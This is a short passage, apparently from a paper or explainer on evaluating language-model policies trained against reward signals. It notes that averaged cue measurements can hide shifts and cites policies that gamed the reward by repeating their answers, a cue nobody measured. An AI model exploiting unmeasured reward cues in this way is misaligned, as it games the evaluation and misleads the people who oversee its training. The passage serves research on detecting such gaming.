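Even the full set of measurements can show only that the listed cues didn't change on average. If half the answers became much more confident and the other half much less, the average could stay the same. A policy could also exploit a cue that nobody thought to measure, as when the policies trained by Li and colleagues began repeating their answers. The test of quality also has to cover what users want. In the length-penalty experiment, multiple-choice accuracy alone would not have shown the loss on open-ended questions.
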